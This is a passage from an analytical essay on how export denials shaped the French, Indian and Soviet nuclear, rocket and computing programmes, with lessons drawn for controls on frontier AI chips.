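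France and China differed in when they had highly enriched uranium. The hydrogen bomb that France tested in 1968 used it, and the French plant at Pierrelatte had been producing it at full rate for only about a year. China had it by 1964 and used it in its first bomb. So the American refusal to sell uranium for weapons probably delayed France's hydrogen bomb.

But the French lacked a good design as well as the uranium. Pierre Billaud, who worked on the programme, puts much of the blame on the French authorities, who gave thermonuclear research little support until 1966. He also says a tip from a foreign source brought the first test forward. Other accounts name the source as William Cook, a senior British weapons scientist, who reportedly confirmed in 1967 that one of the French team's own ideas was right.

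Secrecy denies know-how, and here it seems to have delayed France somewhat. But the Americans had kept the same secret from the Soviet Union and China, which made thermonuclear weapons a priority earlier than France did. Nobody can know how much longer the French would have needed without the tip, which may have saved them months or years and came from a country that was supposed to be keeping the same secret.

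### The computers that Washington refused

Weapon designers use computers to simulate explosions, so a faster machine lets them learn more from each test. The CEA wanted a CDC 6600, then the fastest computer in the world, which the American firm Control Data had announced in the early 1960s. It was also interested in a very large IBM machine.

Rusk had left two computer cases undecided in his letter about uranium. No treaty obliged the United States to sell these machines. Rusk thought the decision should depend on how much a refusal would hold back the French weapons programme, and on whether a sale would make the United States look like a major supplier to it. According to Mounier-Kuhn, Washington refused the export licence in May 1965. Some accounts give the date as 1966, when newspapers reported a refusal.

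The refusal did not last long for civil work. In October 1966 the French finance minister, Michel Debré, and the US Treasury Secretary, Henry Fowler, reached a compromise that let the civil side of the CEA buy American supercomputers. It received a CDC 6600 in October 1967 and an IBM 360/91 in 1968. The ban stayed in place for the CEA's military division.

The restrictions loosened slowly for the weapons designers. The Wilson Center's *National Security Decision Memorandum 103, 'Military Cooperation with France'* (1971) records President Nixon's decision that year to let France import more powerful computers. The largest remained off limits. In 1974 American officials advised IBM not to pursue French interest in a computer for weapons work. Control Data meanwhile took an order for its newer CDC 7600, partly because Kissinger, by then Secretary of State, had told the French that he would view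 a request favorably.

IBM found out and complained. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt wrote that officials at three agencies would not approve the licence because the only guidance they had still forbade it. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt recommended letting France buy one advanced computer from whichever American firm it chose. Kissinger rejected this in 1975, but by May 1976 he had changed his mind. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, he argued that a refusal might slow French weapons work somewhat but would not prevent it. France could try to make do by combining several less advanced American computers that it already had. Ford did not mark a decision on the memorandum.

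Kissinger's argument fits what had already happened. France tested its hydrogen bomb a little over three years after the 1965 refusal. The CEA had earlier bought an IBM Stretch, the fastest computer of its day and far more powerful than anything American designers had used for their hydrogen bomb in 1952. The refusal kept the newest machines from the French designers, but they still had enough computing power to design the bomb.

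### Plan Calcul

In July 1966 de Gaulle approved Plan Calcul, a government programme to create a French computer industry. The refused licences were one reason. Another was that the American company General Electric had taken control of Bull, the largest French computer maker, in 1964 and then dropped two of Bull's computers. The historians Russell and Schafer cite both events as sources of French anxiety about computing. France might well have started a programme after losing Bull even if the United States had let the CEA buy every computer it asked for.

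American officials attributed the technology gap to conditions in Europe. In a telegram of June 1966, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964-1968, Volume XXXIV*, Under Secretary George Ball blamed European firms that were too small and spent too little on research. President Johnson's science adviser, Donald Hornig, pointed to management, investment and the size of European markets. Both men had an interest in playing down the role of American policy, but Hornig was right that Europeans could buy modern computers on the open market. The licensing dispute concerned a few very large machines for one customer.

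In December 1966, the government combined existing French firms into a new company, the Compagnie Internationale d'Informatique (CII), to free France from dependence on American computers. However, CII's first computers used an American design, which it licensed from Scientific Data Systems, a Californian company.

The plan also poorly matched the need that had helped prompt it. Mounier-Kuhn describes its target as mid-range business computers and calls the plans for a large scientific computer very vague. The compromise on the CEA's civil computers came two months before CII was founded, so the CEA, the most obvious French customer for a domestic supercomputer, could already buy an American one for everything except weapons.

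CII produced its own computers. It released the Iris 50 in 1970 and the larger Iris 80 in 1971, along with a small computer, the Mitra 15, which sold well during the 1970s. Mounier-Kuhn puts the Iris 80 at about the level of the IBM 360/60, which was not IBM's fastest model and had been announced in 1964, roughly seven years earlier.

The government spent more than $100 million on the plan in its first five years and expected to spend more than that in the next five. It wanted CII to reach $200 million in yearly revenue before 1975. In 1971 IBM still had over half the market in almost every European country, and the head of the French computing agency warned that Europe would not have a computer industry unless its countries worked together.

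CII then joined Siemens of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands to form Unidata, which shipped its first computers in 1974. The partnership soon collapsed. The new president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, had long opposed Plan Calcul, and one of CII's French shareholders did not want its rival Siemens to dominate European computing. In 1976 CII merged into Honeywell-Bull, the successor to the company that General Electric had taken over.

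### Why France succeeded at one and failed at the other

The French state was the bomb's only customer, and it would have bought a French bomb no matter how much better American ones were. Paul Bonnet, a French weapons engineer, recalled in a published discussion, *Débat*, that the first version's functionality was very doubtful. The air force still had it in service on time, in 1963, and a better version followed. Even the first version gave France much of the deterrent it wanted.

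CII had to sell to banks, ministries and factories that could compare its computers with IBM's. Matching a seven-year-old IBM design with the Iris 80 was an engineering achievement, but it gave customers little reason to switch. IBM was also still improving its products, so CII had to keep up with a competitor, unlike the French bomb-makers, who had to reach a fixed standard.

The two refusals also differed in one part of the entry condition, the share of the market that French producers could reach. Nobody would sell France a nuclear weapon that it could use as it liked, so domestic producers had the whole market. American computers remained on sale to almost everyone in France, so the computer refusal alarmed the government but brought CII few customers. By 1969 France had 148 large computers, more than any other country in Europe, and Control Data alone had installed 32 machines there.

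Even the CEA preferred American machines. *Staying with IBM, Shunning National Champions* describes how the CEA and the national research computing centre insisted on the most powerful computers available, whoever made them. Regional universities accepted less powerful French machines. The government could make its own offices buy from CII, but forcing its best scientists to do so would have slowed the research it wanted to protect.

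Money mattered too, because France could afford to build a bomb but its home market was too small to support a computer industry on IBM's scale, and CII found few buyers abroad. Pierrelatte alone cost several times what the government planned to spend on Plan Calcul over a decade. IBM spent about $5 billion on its System/360 family of computers and could recover the cost from customers all over the world.

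*Plan Calcul* (Kuo, 2022) shows that France came to run its computer programme much like its bomb programme. Officials had wanted to avoid a state arsenal, in which the government pays for a product, directs its manufacture and then buys it. They ended up doing all three because private demand never grew large enough to replace the state's. Although this approach can produce a weapon that only the state needs, it does not make a company competitive with firms that sell to everyone.

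Frontier AI resembles both uranium enrichment and computing in some ways. A government could be the main customer for a domestic AI chip and keep buying it at a loss, as France did with enriched uranium. But the chip would have to keep up with an advancing frontier, at least until a pause stopped the advance, and France could not keep up in computing. In 2005, forty years after the United States refused it the CDC 6600, the CEA's military division finally got a supercomputer from a French company, Bull, but the machine used American processors.

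## What did India build after it was cut off?

India lost access to Canadian and American nuclear technology in the 1970s, failed to get the supercomputer it wanted in 1987, and lost a deal for Russian rocket engine technology in 1993. Though much poorer than France, it later built its own power reactors, supercomputers and rocket engine. Goswami treats India as the leading example of a country that turned denial into a long-term advantage. Whether that is right depends on what India already had at the time of each refusal and what it kept buying afterwards.

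### Reactors on a Canadian design

India began building its main nuclear research centre, at Trombay near Bombay, in 1954. The next year Canada agreed to supply a research reactor and the United States the heavy water for it, according to the Nuclear Museum. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium, so India did not need an enrichment plant. The reactor, CIRUS, started up in July 1960. India had promised to use it only for peaceful purposes.

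Canada then sold India a reactor for generating electricity, to be built in the state of Rajasthan. *Exporting Disaster*, a critical history of Canada's reactor exports, dates the agreement for this first reactor to 1963. It was based on the Douglas Point reactor in Ontario, which did not enter service until 1967, so India was getting one of Canada's newest designs. Rajasthan-1 began operating in 1973. The Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones* describes it as the model for the later reactors that India kept outside international inspection.

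In September 1972 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi authorised work on a nuclear explosive. A team of about 75 scientists and engineers built it with plutonium from CIRUS, according to Atomic Archive's *The Peaceful Explosion*, and exploded it in the Rajasthan desert on 18 May 1974. Foreign suppliers had been helping India for almost twenty years by then. India's first nuclear test led them to deny it their technology, so denial cannot explain the test.

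Canada froze its nuclear assistance to India. In 1975 seven supplier governments began meeting in London to agree on what they would export and on what conditions, in meetings which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 the US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act required buyers of American reactors and fuel to open all their nuclear facilities to international inspectors. India refused, which put at risk the fuel supply for two American reactors that it had run at Tarapur since 1969.

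But India already had the design it would use for decades. The second Rajasthan reactor was partly built when Canada left, and Indian engineers finished it. They then built more reactors of about the same size before moving on to larger ones.

| Reactor | Capacity | Entered commercial operation | Years to build | Who designed and built it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan-1 | 200 MW | 1973 | 8 | Canadian design, built with Canadian help |
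| Rajasthan-2 | 200 MW | 1981 | 13 | Canadian design, finished by India |
| Madras-1 | 220 MW | 1984 | 13 | Canadian design, adapted and built by India |
| Narora-1 | 220 MW | 1991 | 14 | Indian version of the same design |
| Tarapur-4 | 540 MW | 2005 | 6 | Larger Indian design |
| Kakrapar-3 | 700 MW | 2023 | 13 | Larger Indian design |

Losing Canada's help seems to have added about five years to each of the early reactors, although shortages of money and heavy water also slowed them. India did learn, and by the early 2000s it could finish a much larger reactor in under six years. But Canada had started up a reactor of about 540 megawatts at Pickering, Ontario, in 1971, and India took another 34 years to reach that size. Denial cannot explain all of this lag, because India's electricity grid would have struggled to handle such large reactors in the 1970s.

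India also continued to receive outside help. The Soviet Union supplied heavy water for Rajasthan-2, and France took over the fuelling of Tarapur in the early 1980s, followed later by China and Russia. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group disagreed about how strictly to treat India, so India could often find one willing to sell. The Soviet Union was a founding member of the group, so Goswami is wrong to say that India could work with Russia at key moments because Russia had not yet joined.

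Denial did little to limit India's weapons. CIRUS kept running, and in 1985 India started up Dhruva, a larger reactor of its own design that also made plutonium. In May 1998 India announced five more nuclear tests. The US Bureau of Export Administration responded with a policy of refusing to let anything on its nuclear control list be exported to India except computers, which it handled separately.

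Uranium supply was a more serious constraint. India's ore is low-grade, and members of the suppliers' group would not sell India natural uranium for reactors closed to inspectors. In the mid-2000s the reactors began to need more uranium than the mines could produce. In 2008 and 2009 they generated only about half the electricity they could have.

In September 2008, at American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule against supplying countries that do not accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. India agreed to open its civilian reactors to inspectors, kept its military ones closed, and repeated its promise not to test again. Imported uranium then let the reactors produce far more electricity. Canada also returned as a supplier. In Ottawa in 2015, Prime Ministers Narendra Modi and Stephen Harper announced a uranium deal that The Tribune describes as ending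 forty years of mistrust.

Goswami sees the waiver as an admission that denial had failed. That is fair for weapons, since India never gave up the bomb. But the waiver was valuable to India because uranium restrictions were still limiting its electricity supply 34 years after its first nuclear test.

At the start of 2026, India had about two dozen power reactors with a combined capacity of just under 9 gigawatts, and they supplied around 3 per cent of its electricity. In the 1980s the government had planned for 10 gigawatts by 2000. More than a fifth of the 2026 capacity came from two reactors at Kudankulam that Russia had supplied.

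### A rocket engine that took twenty years

The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) wanted to launch heavy communications satellites into geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. To do this, it needed a cryogenic engine, which burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen and gets more push from each kilogram of propellant than other chemical engines. Hydrogen is liquid only below about minus 253 degrees Celsius, so the pumps, seals and tanks are very hard to make.

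ISRO started its own programme in 1986 but also looked for a seller. According to the Indian magazine Frontline, Japan refused, and talks with the United States failed. France asked for 10 billion rupees and wanted to limit commercial use of its engine. ISRO was inclined to accept, but the finance ministry thought the price was too high. India had already wasted precious years on these negotiations, according to Down To Earth's *Rocket row will delay space plan*.

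In 1991 India signed a contract with Glavkosmos, a Soviet space agency, for engines and the technology to make them. ISRO then set aside its own programme, as The Wire Science notes. This suggests that India would have made the Russian engine under licence if other governments had let the deal go ahead.

The United States objected under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement among supplier governments to restrict exports of rockets that could carry nuclear weapons. In May 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on ISRO and Glavkosmos. The sanctions barred both organisations for two years from receiving licensed American exports, selling to the United States or winning its government contracts, according to the American announcement published by the Federation of American Scientists.

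A cryogenic engine would make a poor weapon because fuelling it and loading it onto a rocket takes days, according to The Wire Science. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) adds that no country has fielded a missile with one. India had already tested a long-range missile, Agni, in 1989, using a solid-fuelled first stage taken from a civilian rocket. The sanctions therefore held back Indian satellite launches more than Indian missiles.

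In 1993 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin reached a compromise that let Russia sell India finished engines but not the technology, according to The Space Review. FlightGlobal reports that the original contract covered two engines and the technology, while the new one covered seven flight engines and two mock-ups for ground tests.

Some of the know-how may have reached India anyway. The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India* reports that Indian scientists claimed Russian experts had given their colleagues drawings of the engine. The engine that ISRO eventually flew used the same combustion cycle as the Russian one and produced about the same thrust.

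ISRO began developing this engine in 1994. By 2010, it had used five of the seven Russian stages and spent 3.92 billion rupees on the contract, according to the Indian government's answer to the lower house of parliament (Lok Sabha, *Import of Cryogenic Engines*, 2010). The Indian engine first flew on 15 April 2010, but the launch failed. Its first successful flight was on 5 January 2014, twenty years after the work began and half a century after an American cryogenic engine first worked in space.

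The denial does not explain all of those twenty years. In 1994 the police in Kerala arrested the head of the cryogenic project, Nambi Narayanan, on spying charges that federal investigators later found to be false. ISRO also had less reason to hurry because it could launch satellites with the Russian engines.

Even so, this programme supports the objection better than any other Indian one. India had given up work on its own engine in favour of a foreign one, returned to it after the refusal, and finished it. In 2017 it flew a larger cryogenic engine with a different design, so it could do more than copy the Russian one. But if a ban takes twenty years to overcome, that may be long enough for the states that impose it.

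### The supercomputer that India was refused, and the one it received

In the mid-1980s India asked for an American supercomputer, the two-processor Cray X-MP/24, to forecast the monsoon. American officials feared that India would use it to design nuclear weapons or that the technology would reach the Soviet Union. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* described a year of deadlock before negotiators reached a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986.

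In October 1987 the United States agreed to sell India the single-processor Cray X-MP/14 for $20 million (Los Angeles Times, *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*). The next month an Indian minister told the upper house of parliament that the smaller machine met India's needs and contained "exactly the same technology" (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A*, 1987). India's weather forecasting centre, NCMRWF, put the computer into service in March 1989.

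Accounts of this story often leave out the delivery. Kuvelkar (2019) states in *Supercomputing in India* that the United States denied the sale and India then set up its own programme. Goswami presents American restrictions as a response to India's nuclear tests of 1998, but India had been building its own supercomputers for ten years by then.

The machine India received came with strict conditions. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the United States kept it under direct American security until 1994. In 1992, the Indian press reported that staff had turned away engineers who wanted to use it for work on a fighter aircraft and missiles, according to a 1993 article by Auerbach reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021). A second sale, of a $10 million Cray for the Indian Institute of Science, collapsed in December 1992 after officials in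 Washington argued about safeguards for two years.

In 1987 India decided to build its own supercomputer. In August 1988 it founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), with 375 million rupees to spend over three years. Patnaik's *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East* gives two main motives: the delays over the Cray and a firm belief that Indian engineers could do the work.

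Cray's machines used a few extremely fast processors. C-DAC instead linked many cheap ones that worked on different parts of a problem at the same time. It finished its first full machine, PARAM 8000, on schedule in 1991 after about 300 person-years of work. The machine had 256 transputers, chips that the British firm Inmos designed for this kind of parallel computing. These chips did all the calculating, though Patnaik writes that C-DAC developed everything itself and "only the chips were imported".

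PARAM 8000 had a theoretical peak of 1 gigaflop, or a billion arithmetic operations a second. A four-processor Cray X-MP peaked at 0.94 gigaflops, according to NCAR's *CRI Cray X-MP*, so the two-processor machine India had asked for would have peaked at about 0.47. The Indian computer's theoretical peak was therefore about twice that of the machine the United States had refused.

PARAM 8000 reached 0.1 to 0.2 gigaflops on real problems, because keeping its 256 processors busy was difficult. A Cray usually ran closer to its peak speed and could use software already written for it. The Cray that India was refused would probably have been at least as useful to its forecasters as PARAM 8000, even though the Cray's design was already nine years old. Cray's newest computer in 1991, the C90, had a peak of about 16 gigaflops.

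By early 1992 C-DAC had found the transputers too weak, and it switched to an American processor, Intel's i860. Auerbach reported in 1993 that PARAM computers sold for about $350,000 and had 14 buyers, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany. A Cray executive complained that the American government had created a competitor. Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project, which campaigned against such exports, thought the policy had worked. He argued that a country's ability to make a pistol is no reason to sell it an assault rifle.

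The evidence on large machines favored Milhollin's side of this argument. Down To Earth's *Giga hit or mega flop?* (May 1998) reported that the new PARAM 10000 could perform 100 billion operations a second and that American machines were about ten times faster. *Export Controls* (1998), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that India still made few supercomputers, that these were less powerful and of lower quality than American, Japanese and European ones, and that they used American microprocessors.

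C-DAC was able to build PARAM in three years because the United States restricted sales of whole computers but not of their components. It could not have built PARAM that quickly if it had also needed to make the processors. A country denied AI chips cannot take this route as easily, because it cannot buy the processors.

### Did denial make India inventive?

In an essay for the Takshashila Institution about the February 2026 paper, Goswami argues that the restrictions drove India to innovate. After the missile control regime cut ISRO off from key technologies, Goswami says, ISRO found workarounds and developed cheap satellite launches that now undercut older providers.

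The rocket India used for its early commercial launches does not fit this account well. The government told parliament in 2010 that it launched foreign satellites on the Polar Satellite Launch Vehicle, a smaller rocket with no cryogenic engine. One of its stages uses the Vikas engine, which India developed from Viking engine technology that France had transferred. India's cheap launches owe at least as much to French help as to any refusal by suppliers.

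The PARAM supercomputer is a better example. India had difficulty buying a Cray, which pushed it towards linking cheap processors together several years before this became the normal way to build a supercomputer, and C-DAC sold the machines abroad. But companies in the United States and Europe were already developing parallel computers, and C-DAC bought its first processors from one of these companies.

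Goswami also concedes that India's self-reliant nuclear effort took decades and used resources that could have gone to other development goals, and that ISRO had to reinvent technology that foreign firms already sold.

Indian institutions often went back to foreign suppliers once they could. By 1996 the United States had relaxed its restrictions on supercomputers, and the weather centre was planning to buy a newer Cray. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which had built its own machines while it could not buy a Cray, was planning to buy one too. The head of its computer division told Martin and Raghuram that the centre's own machines would need modifying for the fast work he had in mind. GAO reported that American firms exported 19 high-performance computers to India between January 1996 and September 1997 without needing individual licences.

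C. K. Raju, who had worked at C-DAC, feared that Indian institutes would neglect their own machines once they had Crays, and that the United States would then again refuse to sell them. India kept building its own machines, but they fell well behind those it could buy. In Kuvelkar's 2019 list of the country's ten fastest supercomputers, four of the top five were Crays. C-DAC's own machine ranked seventh, with about an eighth of the leader's peak speed, and ran on Intel processors. A national programme that began in 2015 has since installed 37 supercomputers with about 50 per cent Indian content, according to Goswami.

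ISRO may also buy from Russia again. The Week's *Russia may possibly fuel ISRO's semi-cryogenic rocket engines* (2026) discusses Russian help with engines that burn kerosene with liquid oxygen. India's most powerful rocket, the LVM3, can carry only about 4,000 kilograms to higher orbits, and a stronger engine of this kind would replace the two Vikas engines in its second stage.

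## Why did Soviet computing fall behind under Western export controls?

For over forty years, Western governments restricted the Soviet Union's access to computers, chips and the machines that make them, a broader and longer denial than France or India faced. The Soviet Union had far more engineers and money than India, a home market largely closed to foreign firms, and spies who collected Western technology on a huge scale, but its computers stayed years behind Western ones.

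### How CoCom worked

CoCom began work in January 1950 with seven members, and by 1953 it included Japan and almost all of NATO. It had no founding treaty and no power to punish anyone, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. At first, American aid kept its members cooperating. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe about $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe. Under a later American law, any country that sold forbidden goods to the Soviet bloc could lose its aid, though Washington never cut off aid for this reason.

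CoCom kept one list for weapons, one for nuclear materials and equipment, and one for industrial goods with a possible military use, such as computers and jet engines. Members argued mostly about the industrial list. They agreed to ban sales of some goods on it, limit the quantities of others, and monitor how buyers used the rest. The embargo grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in early 1952, during the Korean War. By mid-1958 members had cut it to 118, and from the mid-1960s it stayed at around 150.

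A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item had to ask for an exception. The members' representatives met weekly in Paris to consider these requests. Any one government could veto a sale, but a government that sold the item anyway broke no law.

In the 1970s, as relations between Washington and Moscow improved, members approved many more exceptions, about 900 a year for most of the decade. Sales under these exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, roughly a tenfold increase after inflation. The United States wanted the strictest embargo, yet it made about half of the requests for exceptions, probably because American firms were often the preferred or only suppliers of computers.

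The controls tightened again after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The United States pressed its allies to restrict even personal computers. *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc*, a news report from July 1984, described angry debate over about 100 American requests, most of which would have strengthened the embargo. According to *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc*, the agreement that followed allowed more types of computer to be sold but banned more of the designs and blueprints for making them. This moved CoCom closer to the position of a 1976 Pentagon task force, which had argued that know-how mattered more than finished products. In January 1988 members agreed to shorten the lists and spend more on enforcing the remaining controls, as Lachica and Browning (1988) reported in *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List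 of Controlled Products*.

### The Soviet Union's own designs

Soviet engineers began designing computers in the late 1940s, around the time CoCom started. The leading designer was Sergei Lebedev, whose institute in Moscow produced the BESM series. The most successful model in the series, the BESM-6, was in production from 1968 to 1987.

The BESM-6 could carry out about a million operations a second. Soviet transistors were fairly slow, so Lebedev's team designed the machine to work on several instructions at once, each at a different stage. It was an original design, and Soviet scientists relied on it for two decades. But IBM's Stretch had reached a similar speed in 1961, and in 1964 the CDC 6600, the machine France wanted, was about three times as fast. The best Soviet design was therefore already about seven years behind the frontier in speed before the country turned to copying.

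Soviet chips were behind too. In late 1965 the American firm RCA made the first large-scale commercial use of integrated circuits, which combine several transistors on one chip, in its Spectra 70/45 computer. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) reports that Soviet industry did not use them successfully in a medium-sized computer until 1972 or 1973.

Ordinary users also had little software for any one machine. Soviet institutes and factories had produced several families of computer, and a program written for one usually would not run on another.

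### The decision to copy IBM

IBM solved this problem for its customers with the System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964. The computers varied widely in size but ran the same programs, so a customer could move to a larger one without rewriting its software.

In 1967 the Soviet leadership resolved to make foreign computers part of a plan to expand production at home. That year the government also announced a new family of computers called Ryad (Russian for "row" or "series"). Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined the project in 1969. By then the partners had apparently decided to copy IBM's System/360, according to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980). The basic effort involved 70 to 80 research and production enterprises.

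The CIA thought the main attraction of IBM's design was its low risk. The design had already sold well, other Western firms had adapted it successfully, and a large amount of software and technical information was available.

Cappiello's *Minding the Gap* (2010) connects the decision to a loosening of Western controls. In 1967 the United States began to allow licences for low-performance computer production lines in Eastern Europe. Within months, Cappiello writes, the Soviet government moved resources from its own computer research to acquiring foreign technology. Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister of the radio industry, later said the country had chosen the wrong path.

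If Cappiello is right, the prospect of getting Western technology did more to end independent Soviet design than denial had. India similarly set aside its own cryogenic engine when it signed a contract for a Russian one. But Soviet specialists had begun studying the System/360 soon after IBM first delivered it, and by 1968 one ministry had invested heavily in adapting the machine's software. The American change could have encouraged the decision but was probably not the main reason for it.

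Soviet engineers did not stop producing original designs altogether. *Soviet Advanced Technology* (Wolcott, 1993) describes a series of projects to build high-performance computers that continued through the 1980s. But Goodman notes that the first machine in the best-known series, the El'brus, appears to follow a design by the American company Burroughs.

### How copying locked in the lag

The Soviet bloc could not start copying an IBM computer until IBM had designed it. The bloc then had to obtain the design, work out how it functioned, adapt it to weaker components and get it into production.

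Obtaining IBM's design was the easiest part of building the Ryad computers. The Soviet Union had legally imported some IBM computers, which allowed it to take part in SHARE, a user group that exchanged programs. It also acquired confidential IBM documents. The CIA found that written information helped the Ryad engineers more than studying IBM hardware did.

Reproducing the components was harder. The first Soviet circuit diagrams for Ryad's chips were identical to those for a popular Texas Instruments series. But Soviet factories had trouble making the chips, and later versions had an extra transistor to make them switch fast enough. American firms solved the same problem by adding gold to exactly the right part of the chip. The CIA judged that Soviet skill in the relevant manufacturing steps was five to seven years behind.

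The differences in components then caused software problems. IBM's computers used microcode, a layer of very basic instructions that tells the circuits how to carry out each command in a program. IBM's microcode depended on the timing of its circuits. Soviet circuits ran at different speeds, so the microcode was practically useless to Soviet engineers, and they had to write their own for each model. They appear to have tried IBM's in an early model, the ES-1020, which may explain why the first machines failed.

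The Soviets could reuse more of IBM's operating system, the software that manages a computer's memory and runs its programs. However, Western experts thought duplicating it took about as long as IBM had taken to write it. Young programmers disliked the tedious work of translating someone else's code. The commands stayed in English, so some operators had to use dictionaries to understand them.

Problems continued in the factories. The Soviet ES-1050 used circuits that were very fast but ran extremely hot, mounted on twelve-layer boards. American designers rarely used more than four layers for that many components, because each extra layer made defects more likely. For long periods after delivery, some ES-1050s barely worked. Goodman adds that total Ryad production may have been only a third of what the government had planned for the first half of the 1970s.

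IBM kept improving its products while all this was happening.

| Step | IBM | Soviet Union | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First family in production | 1964–65 (System/360) | 1972 (Ryad I) | 7–8 years |
| Next family reaches customers | 1970–71 (System/370) | 1979 (Ryad II) | 8–9 years |
| Main memory made of chips | 1971 | Not before late 1980 | At least 9 years |

IBM took about six years to move from one computer family to the next, and the Soviet Union took about seven. At that rate, the lag would grow by about a year with each new family. Even if Soviet engineers had matched IBM's pace, the lag would have stayed the same. But if IBM had stopped improving its computers in 1965, the Soviet bloc would have roughly caught up in the early 1970s.

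The Ryad project gave the Soviet bloc a large computer industry. Nearly all the parts in the East German ES-1040 came from East Germany or the Soviet Union, so the factories could probably have kept making it without Western supplies. But the industry was not independent, because it relied on IBM for each new generation of computers.

### Theft and the Farewell documents

In 1963 the KGB set up a section called Directorate T to acquire Western technology. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were stealing it around the world, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*. Western governments learned much of what they knew about this from the Farewell documents, which Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer in the directorate, passed to French intelligence in 1981 and 1982. "Farewell" was his French code name.

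*Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985) describes two Soviet programmes for acquiring Western technology. In one, weapons designers and factories sent requests to the Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet arms production. The commission approved a budget for each request and assigned the request to the KGB, military intelligence or another agency. One request from the mid-1970s asked for technical documents on three models of the IBM 370. In the early 1980s the commission issued more than 3,500 requests a year, and the agencies satisfied about a third of them.

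The second programme acquired manufacturing equipment in larger quantities, often by diverting legal shipments. Over about ten years, the Soviet Union obtained more than 2,500 pieces of Western equipment for making chips and other microelectronics.

Some Western companies knowingly sold restricted equipment. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied advanced milling machines that a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused at first, but agreed after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment.

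A lot of restricted technology reached the Soviet Union despite the controls, but people disagree about how much the country gained from it. The Pentagon said that copying one American machine for testing memory chips had saved several hundred person-years of work, and that the Soviet Union could absorb stolen technology far better than Western governments had believed. The Pentagon wanted tighter controls, so it had a reason to emphasise how useful the thefts were. *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023), a Hoover Institution study, argues by contrast that the Soviet Union often acquired finished products without the skills, suppliers and management it needed to develop or even maintain them.

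### How far behind was it?

Estimates of the Soviet lag vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The 1980 CIA study looked at general-purpose computers as complete products. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared different kinds of equipment separately. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports a Pentagon estimate for microelectronics based on the Farewell documents. It also reports Maurice Mountain's estimate of how much the Pentagon's export controls, which he directed, contributed to the American lead.

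| Estimate | What it measures | Western lead |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1980 | General-purpose computer products in the mid-1970s | About 7 years |
| CIA, 1980 forecast | Computers in use in the late 1980s | About 15 years |
| CIA, 1985 | Internal memory devices | At least 3 years |
| CIA, 1985 | High-performance magnetic storage | More than 10 years |
| Pentagon | Microelectronics in the mid-1970s | 10–12 years |
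| Pentagon | Microelectronics in the mid-1980s | 4–6 years |
| Mountain, 1978 | Electronics lead to which controls contributed | 2–5 years |

The lag appears to double in little more than a decade between the first two rows, but part of the increase may come from a difference in what they measure. The first row refers to products and the second to computers in use, and organisations keep computers for years after newer ones appear. The second row is also a forecast rather than a record of what happened.

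The Pentagon's figures suggest that the Soviet Union was catching up quickly in microelectronics while falling further behind in computers. Both could be true, because a country can improve its chips with stolen equipment and still take years to turn them into reliable computers with useful software. But the CIA's 1986 estimate put Soviet semiconductors eight to nine years behind, well outside the Pentagon's range for about the same time. At least one estimate was probably wrong, unless they covered very different kinds of chips.

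Only Mountain tried to estimate the effect of the controls. His estimate is difficult to interpret because controls can contribute to a lead without causing all of it. He was also judging a policy that he ran.

The Soviet Union was a major military power despite these lags. In 1985 the Pentagon judged that the Soviet Union had reached an adequate level in nearly all important military technologies, even though it still depended on the West for new ideas. In the terms used earlier, it was a capable state in military technology but far from the frontier in computing.

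### Why did it stay behind?

Levin and colleagues found no substantial evidence that export controls significantly affected Soviet technology, and they blame the planned economy for the gap with the West. They point out that the gap did not close when the United States relaxed its controls in 1969, or after it tightened them ten years later. If the controls had caused most of the gap, easier access should have narrowed it.

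This is good evidence that the controls were not the main cause, but it doesn't show that they had no effect. In the 1970s, CoCom still withheld the most advanced computers and much of the technology for making them. The controls also loosened just as the Soviet bloc committed to copying IBM, which could have kept it behind even with better access.

Levin and colleagues also note that the US Commerce Department denied fewer than 5 per cent of licence applications for exports to the Soviet Union in 1978. This is a poor measure of how strict the controls were, because a firm that expects a refusal is unlikely to apply.

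If the Pentagon was right that stolen technology cut the American lead in microelectronics by about six years, keeping that technology from the Soviet Union would have left the lead much wider. It is hard to argue both that Soviet theft was very damaging and that tighter controls would have made no difference. The argument that the controls hardly mattered holds only if the Soviet Union made poor use of what it obtained.

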